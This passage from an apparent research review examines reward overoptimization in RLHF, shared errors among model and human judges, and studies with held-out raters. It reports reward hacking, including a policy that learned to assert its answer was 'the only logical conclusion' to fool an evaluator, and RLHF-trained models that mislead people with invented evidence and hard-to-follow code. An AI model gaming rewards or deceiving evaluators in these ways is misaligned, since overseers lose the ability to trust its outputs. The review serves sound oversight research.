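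Human ratings are also noisy, so the lowest of ten is often a slip. If the noise is normally distributed, the minimum of ten ratings has about 3.4 times the noise variance of their mean.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a smaller version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts, then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models, each on all of this data, varying only the random seed used for fine-tuning.

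The researchers optimized with best-of-n up to $n$ = 12,500. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models with noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher with clean labels. When the labels were noisy, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the penalty did not.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, compared with about 20% under the disagreement penalty, so training on the mean was moving the policy towards replies that some models overrated. Ensembles of four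 or five models gave most of the benefit.

These conditions suit an ensemble well. Randomly flipped labels don't teach any consistent mistake, and using a gold model again rules out shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used real human preferences and came to a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the text each model saw. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary validation data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 replies, their choices differed more than half the time.

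One study compared ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the largest of these reward models picked the best of many summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary summaries. It preferred the picks 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen them, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

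In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training score rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But the larger model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble. The team found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had never seen those comparisons, as the judge. An evaluator outside the ensemble can therefore underestimate reward hacking if it learned from the same raters.

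The team also found hacks that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- A chat assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of the replies in the human comparisons and about half of the replies after training.
- Summaries trained on people's preferences doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the original post doubled as well.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that asserts less has fewer chances to be wrong.

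These hacks seem to have different origins. Lists were equally common among the replies that raters preferred and those they rejected, so the preference for lists probably came from an error in the reward models, not from the raters. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar replies. People, including the training raters, could notice that half the answers had turned into lists. The longer summaries are a harder case, because raters already slightly preferred longer and more extractive summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Fresh raters with the same slight preference might approve of the longer summaries, at least until they became absurdly long.

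### Model judges that fail together

Panel members from different makers, trained on different data, should make less similar errors. Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026) tried this on grade-school maths in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and used an evaluator's answer to the question "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. The evaluator didn't see the right answer. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the right answers.

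With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and claim it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator tended to accept that claim.

The researchers then used a panel of four evaluators: the model itself, plus fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed just as before because the same phrases misled most of the evaluators. The rule for combining their scores was already fairly cautious, since it averaged the logarithms of their probabilities, which gives low probabilities extra weight. If three evaluators give a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, whereas an ordinary average would be 75%.

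Such panels may add little beyond a single judge. Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of judges in a panel of four small reward models from three families, using a fifth model from another family as the standard of quality. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be slightly too low, since the fifth model's own errors look like errors that the panel shares. Using all four models instead of one reduced the overrating of best-of-32 winners by 33% with one text generator and 46% with another, but the winners' shortfall from the best available reply shrank by only 10% and 16%.

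Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using a panel of five judges on maths problems with known answers. None was clearly better than the plain mean at finding correct answers. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although over a third had one among the 32 candidates. The generator was very weak, so differences between the methods would have been hard to detect.

Larger models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the first five to 1.96. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. On a task closer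 to human feedback, choosing the better of two replies, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, and the best judge scored 95.5% to the panel's 92.7%.

Changing the prompt barely affected the correlation between the judges' errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. The judges with the most similar errors came from different companies, so knowing which company made each judge is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as a spread of opinions.

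Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they had different makers and sizes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported an overlap of 87% among models that erred, often because one wrong option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

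Overlapping errors also make a model less reliable as a held-out judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

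### Are people's errors less alike?

Kohli's data allow a rough comparison between people and models, because 100 people had labelled every item. Ten of these labels, drawn at random, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. This implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 among people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among the models.

However, the comparison unfairly favors people because it treats the majority label as the truth. If most people make the same mistake, it counts as the right answer, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The human figure therefore captures individual and minority errors but not the shared error that matters most for held-out raters.

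Forecasting avoids this difficulty, since events settle who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The human and model figures come from different questions, and some of the correlation is luck, since two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 50% chance are off by the same amount whatever happens. Still, the gap is large and in the same direction as Kohli's. A human panel of any size is equivalent to at most 10 independent people if the correlation is 0.1, and at most 3.3 if it is 0.3.

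Adding people to a panel of models probably helps, then, but their errors may not be independent of the models' errors. Spiro found that human forecasters' average errors on five topics before ChatGPT's release had much the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Five topics are very few, but models could plausibly have learned some common human mistakes from human writing.

Correlations between members' errors on ordinary items are also weak evidence of how correlated their errors will be on a trained policy's replies. Training against a panel favours replies on which the members' errors coincide, so a panel equivalent to five independent raters on ordinary replies may be equivalent to fewer by the end of training. A developer should measure the correlation again on the trained policy's replies, using cases where the right answer is known.

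*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* analyzed more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. The crowd did better than its average member, but social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. Raters on a panel should therefore judge separately.

Weighting raters by their records often does worse than taking the plain mean. Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that small samples give poor estimates of each person's accuracy and of the correlations between people, which makes the weights unstable. A cruder method is to average only the people with the best records. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* recommends this when there are perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from. Both methods need correct answers to build the records, because a record based only on agreement with other raters rewards people for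 sharing common errors.

Another option is to require agreement between groups that usually disagree. Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, works this way. Its algorithm attributes part of each rating to how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint and part to how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. Only the second part counts towards publishing the note.

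In the four-part model, this removes much of the pool-specific error and keeps $Q + S$. A note that appeals to only one political camp fails, but a false note that both camps believe can pass. A developer could similarly average the ratings within each pool and take the lowest average. Individual raters' mistakes would mostly cancel out before any pool could block a reply. The developer would first need to correct for differences in strictness, and a pool with unusual taste could still block good replies.

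### Inside the panel or outside it

Suppose a developer trains a model on feedback from ten raters in one pool and can recruit ten more from another. The new raters could join the training panel or stay out of training and judge the trained model.

In the four-part example, adding the held-out raters to the panel increases the gain in true quality from 1.17 to 1.23, about 5%. The improvement is small because the pools differ little. If pool-specific error had a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the improvement would be about 14%. So a new pool is most useful in training when its judgments differ consistently from the first pool's, and the developer can only find out whether they differ by collecting the new pool's judgments separately. This suggests holding a new pool out first, then moving it into training if it disagrees in ways the developer wants the policy to reflect. The next check would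 then need another pool.

Holding out raters leaves fewer comparisons for training, but this matters very little, as the earlier calculation from Aouad and colleagues' formula showed. Training loses more by missing the held-out pool's perspective, which matters when there are only two pools and hardly at all when there are ten. With ten pools of ten raters, moving the held-out pool into training would improve quality by only about 0.1%.

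Training without a check can lose much more of the gain. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a policy trained to four times the ideal KL divergence loses 39% of the best possible gain, and at 7.4 times it loses all of it. The training raters could catch the part of this loss that comes from the reward model's own errors, but not the part that comes from their pool's tastes. A developer with two pools should therefore usually keep one out of training, and a developer with many should use all but one or two for training.

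If both pools share an error, it makes no difference where the second pool is used, and the money may be better spent on obtaining correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator that was shown the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and accuracy remained stable. When the evaluator was shown correct answers for only 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. One possible reason is that their method rewards a reply only for beating other replies to the same prompt. Once every reply contains the persuasive phrases, they no longer give any reply an advantage, but correct replies are still rewarded on the prompts where the evaluator has the answer.

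## Experiments with human raters who took no part in training

Reward models and model judges are cheap substitutes for new raters, but they can't show how far one group's approval generalizes to another. The best-known direct test of this was part of OpenAI's InstructGPT project.

### InstructGPT's held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. The contractors had passed a screening test that measured how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. They wrote example answers and ranked model outputs for training, then judged outputs in the main evaluation. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

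To test whether the model had merely learned the training raters' tastes, the team hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. This group supplied no training data and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did, so the transfer ratio was close to 1.

The held-out raters, who were not screened, also agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, on 77.3% of comparisons versus 72.6%. Perhaps they mostly compared finished models, whose replies differ more clearly than those in a typical training batch.

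The team then split the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data and used cross-validation to test how well reward models predict the choices of unfamiliar raters. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. (An appendix swaps the two figures, probably by mistake.) Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance with the left-out raters (19.6 of 22.4 points).

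These accuracies allow a rough forecast of the transfer ratio. Suppose that reward scores and raters' judgments are jointly normal, as in the earlier theory, with a correlation of $\rho$. The reward model then predicts a comparison correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% for training raters implies a correlation of 0.65 with their judgments, and its accuracy of 69.6% for held-out raters implies a correlation of 0.58. If both groups' judgments vary equally, light training against the reward model should raise held-out raters' approval about 89% as much as training raters' approval (0.58/0.65).

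A ratio of 0.89 would be hard to detect in the main experiment. The training raters' 85% is 35 points above an even split. At that ratio, the held-out raters' result would be 31 points above, or 81%, and with error bars of about 3 points the two results would look much the same. "About the same rate" is therefore compatible with a modest amount of pool-specific error.

### What the InstructGPT test leaves open

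The forecast holds only near the start of training. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data involved outputs from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the accuracies provide little evidence about errors that a policy finds later in training.

InstructGPT was unlikely to exploit its feedback severely, because the team used human ratings to decide how hard to train it. They tried a range of KL penalties, and ratings were best near the default and poor both with no penalty and with one 100 times the default. They also tried several learning rates and kept the checkpoints with the highest human ratings. The held-out raters therefore judged a policy that other people had already rated highly. Choosing a policy this way is sensible product development, but it made the comparison an easy test of transfer.

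The held-out raters were very similar to the training raters. Both groups came from the same vendors, and the training raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also reflects their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases.

Raters who follow the same instructions can make the same errors. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers suspect that the model hedged like this because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A new rater with the same instructions might well reward such hedging too.

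The instructions changed in one respect. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This makes the model's win in the final evaluation a little more impressive, because the raters were applying a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it.

Nobody checked the held-out raters' choices against correct answers, and most of the prompts had no correct answer, since 57% were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Separate tests suggest some of the improvement was real. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The larger InstructGPT models also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common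 misconceptions.

The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception, doing slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Held-out raters, like training raters, strongly preferred InstructGPT at every size. TruthfulQA's questions are unlike most customers' prompts, so the small model may well have been better at the tasks people saw. Still, the agreement between the two groups of raters did not indicate that the model would score lower on TruthfulQA.

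### Why writing leaves stronger traces than rating

Geva and colleagues' results on language questions look much worse for annotators whose examples were not used in training. For each dataset, the table compares the accuracy of BERT, an early language model from Google, on examples written by five groups of five such annotators with its accuracy on random held-out examples.

| Dataset | Annotators | Examples | Average change in accuracy | Range across the five groups |
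|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 5,457 | −16.7 points | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 11,096 | −1.1 points | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | 402,517 | −0.8 points | −4.6 to +2.5 |

OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and BERT normally scored about 52%. The 17-point drop therefore removes around 60% of the model's advantage over guessing, while InstructGPT's reward models lost an eighth of theirs. The CommonsenseQA figures for any single group are too noisy to conclude much from, since results for the same group typically varied by 7 to 11 points between repetitions.

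In these datasets, annotators wrote the text that the model had to interpret, and people's writing is recognizable. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify who wrote a question from its text alone. Its F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators, but below 0.5 on MNLI. Telling the model who had written each question also raised its accuracy, by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and by less than 2 points on the other two datasets.

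A rater who chooses between two machine-written replies adds no words of their own. Each choice gives the reward model at most one bit of information, and much of it reflects what any rater would have chosen. A rater's personal taste shows up only as a tendency across many choices. This probably explains why reward models generalized much better to new raters than BERT did to new writers.

The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because InstructGPT's first training stage imitated answers that the training raters had written. Their writing habits could have entered the policy then, and the held-out raters evidently didn't mind. Weak traces in ratings can also grow during training, as when a slight preference for longer summaries led to summaries twice as long. The drops that Geva and colleagues measured are therefore a poor estimate of how much approval a policy would lose with new raters,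 but they show that the number of people matters, since the smallest pool had by far the largest drop.

### Researchers and hired raters

An earlier OpenAI project had a much wider gap between pools of raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked workers at Scale AI to choose the best of four outputs. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of such choices. They agreed with the workers only 38% of the time when picking the most positive text, and 46% when picking the best summary of a Reddit post. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

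After training on 60,000 of the workers' choices, the policy summarized mostly by copying whole sentences. The workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary of it 97% of the time.

Copying does make summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. But they concluded that the workers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, perhaps because checking for copied text is quick. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same humans who had trained it.

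A second group of Scale workers with the same instructions and pay would have had the same reason to look for copied sentences, and would probably have approved as well. The researchers noticed the problem because they had more time than the workers and a clearer idea of the goal.

A follow-up project with new raters gives some idea of how much of this enthusiasm was specific to the original pool. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) again used Reddit posts and news articles. They recruited raters from three vendors, trained them in detail and gave them regular feedback. Simple copying did poorly with these raters on Reddit posts, although it had beaten human-written summaries 97% of the time in the earlier project. On news articles, the new raters again preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. The researchers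 checked those ratings themselves and mostly agreed with them.

The preference for text copied from Reddit posts largely disappeared with a new pool of raters, but the preference for text copied from news articles remained. That preference may have been good judgment, since news articles tend to put the main points first and Reddit posts don't. Stiennon and colleagues also filtered the posts, limited the length of summaries and wrote new instructions, so the reversal on Reddit posts can't be attributed to the new raters alone.

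Raters in the second project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This met the team's goal, since it had defined a good summary as one that the researchers would judge good. But raters who had learned to judge as the researchers do were less useful as an independent check.

Improvements don't transfer completely to new raters even when nobody is exploiting the feedback. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries through small edits, then showed both versions to different people, who preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. If we assume the editors always preferred their own edits, the gain shrinks from 50 points above an even split to 34, a transfer ratio of 0.68. A developer therefore needs a benchmark like this before interpreting a low ratio as a sign of exploitation.

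### Experts and the public

Forcing people to pick a winner can exaggerate how much two groups of raters differ. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared highly educated in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of replies on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called the pair equal and the other picked a winner.

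Among pairs with a winner, the groups were consistent 77% of the time and opposed 6.5% of the time, so when both named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time. If raters had been forced to choose, many of the near ties would have been decided at random, and the two groups' preferences would have seemed to conflict more than they did.

This is encouraging evidence that preferences transfer between experts and the public, at least for ordinary replies. The replies all came from one model, Baichuan2-13B, and had not been optimized to please either group. If a policy learned to impress the public but not the experts, the resulting pairs would presumably fall among the 4.5%, and training could make such pairs much more common.

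Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge 85 pairs, selected mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the experts on 64% and the public on 44%. A model judge may resemble one group of people more than another, so a developer who replaces held-out raters with a model is also choosing which group's judgments to favor.

### When experts hold different standards

But experts don't necessarily agree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm.

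The reliability of one psychiatrist's rating, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality. Combining all qualities, it was 0.27. If $r$ is the reliability of one rating, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists gives a reliability of 0.53, and it would take about eight psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. Jafari and colleagues doubt that averaging is the right response, because it can produce a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

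Part of this disagreement wouldn't affect a held-out check. When one rater is consistently stricter than another, the reliability figure counts it as disagreement, but a comparison of gains removes that difference. The raters' different standards for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of AI, would still affect the check. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

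Suppose a developer trained a policy on the first psychiatrist's boundary scores. The policy would learn to add the reminder to every reply, and that psychiatrist's scores would jump. The second psychiatrist was already satisfied with many replies, so he or she might see little improvement. The transfer ratio could be close to zero even though neither psychiatrist had made a mistake and the policy hadn't deceived anyone. Whether the low ratio would be a warning depends on whose standard the developer meant to follow.

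Disagreement also varied with the subject and the model. The psychiatrists differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD. On boundaries, they disagreed more about GPT-5's replies than about any other model's. A developer who measures agreement between raters on one model's output can't assume it will be the same for the next model.

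### Differences of degree and differences of direction

A low transfer ratio can mean that held-out raters care less about an improvement, or that some of them think it makes things worse. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) separates these cases statistically. It reanalyzes ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes.

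Higashi used ten-fold cross-validation over people, so each person's judgments tested a model that had learned only from others. The simplest model gives everyone the same taste. The next lets people put more or less weight on shared qualities, without reversing anyone's preference. A third also lets a person prefer the opposite of what most people prefer. The models that allow personal differences estimate each new person's taste from a few of that person's judgments, then predict the rest.

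For ratings of facial attractiveness, the average of other people's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with a new person's ratings. Adding 20 of the new person's own ratings raised this to 0.62. Allowing for people with reversed tastes added almost nothing. For artworks, personal information improved predictions about three times as much as it did for faces, and 28% of raters disagreed with the majority about whether figurative art is better than abstract art.

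If people value the same qualities and differ only in how much weight they give them, a change that improves those qualities should please everyone to some degree, and held-out raters will also report a gain, though its size may differ. If some people have opposite tastes, the same change will please most people and annoy the rest. An average win rate does not distinguish these cases, but a developer can check by calculating a separate win rate for each rater, provided that each makes enough comparisons to rule out chance.

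The share of people with reversed tastes was much smaller when a different sample of raters judged the same artworks, so the disagreement a developer finds in one pool may be a poor guide to the disagreement in another. The raters were also judging fixed images and jokes by taste, and nobody trained a model to win their approval. Tastes in written answers could follow a different pattern, especially where answers can be right or wrong.

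### Systems that look for common ground

Some systems are designed to write statements that a particular group can agree on, so they have to please new people. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups in the UK for written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's opinion, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

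Of the 3,211 people who took part, 1,524 supplied training data. The researchers recruited new participants for every session, so no one in the evaluation sessions had taken part in training. The evaluation questions were also absent from training. Participants preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time over those of a model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best of the human-written opinions.

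The most informative comparison for held-out raters is between the language model with the final selection step and the same model without it. Participants preferred the version with selection. The two versions differed only in whether the reward model chose among drafts, so a reward model trained on some people's ratings picked statements that other people liked better.

Another result suggests that the system had learned more than a pleasant tone. The researchers sometimes left out some members' opinions without telling the group, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. If people had simply liked the style, leaving out their opinions shouldn't have made a difference.

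The design may have helped the results transfer to new people. The reward model took each person's opinion as input, so its scores didn't depend on new people sharing the training participants' views. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also very light optimization. The study gives no transfer ratio, because the training participants didn't rate the finished system alongside the new participants.

Tessler et al. (2024) built on this approach in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their "Habermas Machine" drafts a group statement from members' opinions and then revises it in response to their criticisms. They trained it over successive rounds of data collection and studied its effects in experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than statements by human mediators. Groups were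 also less divided after the discussion, which didn't happen when people merely shared opinions. The preference for its statements over the human mediators' was fairly small, at 56% according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*.

In these studies, approval is much closer to the goal than it is for medical answers, for example. If a group wants a statement that its members endorse, their endorsement is most of what needs measuring. But people can endorse a statement that rests on a shared factual mistake or is too vague to settle anything. Success with new participants shows that they found the statements acceptable, but the factual claims need a separate check.

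### Approval at different strengths of training

All of these tests evaluate a finished system. To see whether exploitation grows with optimization, fresh raters would have to judge policies at several strengths of training. Among the summary experiments, the closest to this is a curve by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

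Light training improved the summaries. With more training, raters' approval fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. The most heavily trained policies went far beyond normal practice, and one reached a KL divergence of 250.

Stiennon and colleagues describe the judges as their labelers and mention no separate pool, so the curve probably shows the training raters' approval. If so, the fall must come mainly from errors in the reward model, which was supposed to have learned these raters' preferences. They could see that the summaries had become worse, so a developer wouldn't have needed fresh raters to find out.

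A second curve, from held-out raters judging the same summaries, would show how much of the effect is specific to the training raters. If both curves peaked at the same optimization strength, held-out raters would add little to the decision about when to stop. If the held-out curve peaked earlier, optimization between the two peaks would have raised ratings only from the training raters.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. By the earlier estimate, testing ten strengths of training would take about 25,000 comparisons from each of the two pools of raters, while Stiennon and colleagues released almost 65,000 comparisons from their project. The main added difficulty would be recruiting enough different people.

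## Experiments that test fresh people against the right answer

Held-out raters' approval alone can't show how much of an improvement is real, so some researchers use tasks with known answers. They can then check whether these raters approve of more outputs because more are correct or because the wrong ones have become more convincing.

### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and articles and another on the programming task described earlier, then asked people to judge each model's outputs from before and after training.

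The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The team kept two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

The team ran the question-answering training twice, with different reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on about 8,500 human judgments of similar arguments. The other was general and trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' replies. The programming training used the reward described earlier, which was based on two simple tests.

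For the question-answering evaluation, the team hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming evaluation, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, never judged the same question twice, and were paid more for correct verdicts. The team had screened out 10 of the original 45 readers, especially those who agreed with everything, and 10 of the 20 programmers.

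| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 76% | 71% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable rewards, puts the fall under the general reward at 1.8 points. Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward, by 23.5 with the general one and by 18.3 in programming. Most individual evaluators got worse, so a few gullible ones can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

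The published figures also make it possible to work out how much of the extra approval was deserved. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, $C$ the share that are correct, and $E$ the share that evaluators misjudge. A misjudged output is either wrong and approved or correct and rejected, which gives

$$\text{wrong and approved} = \frac{A + E - C}{2} \qquad \text{correct and approved} = \frac{A - E + C}{2}$$

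Almost all of the increase in approval came from wrong outputs. With the general reward, approval ($A$) rose by 9.4 points, rater error ($E$) rose by 7.4 and correctness ($C$) fell by 1.8, so wrong approvals rose by 9.3 points and correct approvals by 0.1, as shares of all outputs. In programming, if we treat correctness as unchanged, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and correct approvals didn't rise. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and correct approvals fell by about 5.

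Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and the tests were more varied.

Training made the wrong outputs harder to recognize. Before training, the question-answering model often made its errors obvious, for instance by defending option A and then switching to B. After training, it argued consistently for one option, and its invented evidence looked relevant. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't easily follow them and relied on tests they wrote themselves. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first of these tests, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of them. In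 one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the misleading outputs, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

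### Whether these evaluators were held out

The question-answering experiment amounts to a test of held-out raters, though the paper doesn't present it as one. The task-specific reward was based on judgments by participants in an earlier study of AI debate, and the general reward on judgments by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The 35 readers were recruited separately, so probably no more than a handful had supplied any of the training data. A policy trained on one group's judgments had learned to mislead another group.

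The people who supplied the training judgments never rated the trained model, so no transfer ratio can be calculated. They might have been fooled more than the new readers, or less. The earlier study's participants had also worked without a time limit, so the two groups differed in working conditions as well as membership.

The programming evaluators were less independent. In a pilot study, the team found that its own subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they judged. It then designed the reward to imitate this habit. The evaluators supplied no training ratings, but the policy was in effect trained to pass their kind of tests. Fresh programmers with other habits, such as trying very large inputs, might have caught more of the errors.

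### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During the question-answering training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to check, it judged that the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer for about 86 to 88% of questions. Neither reward model saw any of the passage.

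Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so there was almost nothing left to reward except a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. They also found that the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The released model had answered "B" to 88.5% of questions even before reinforcement learning.

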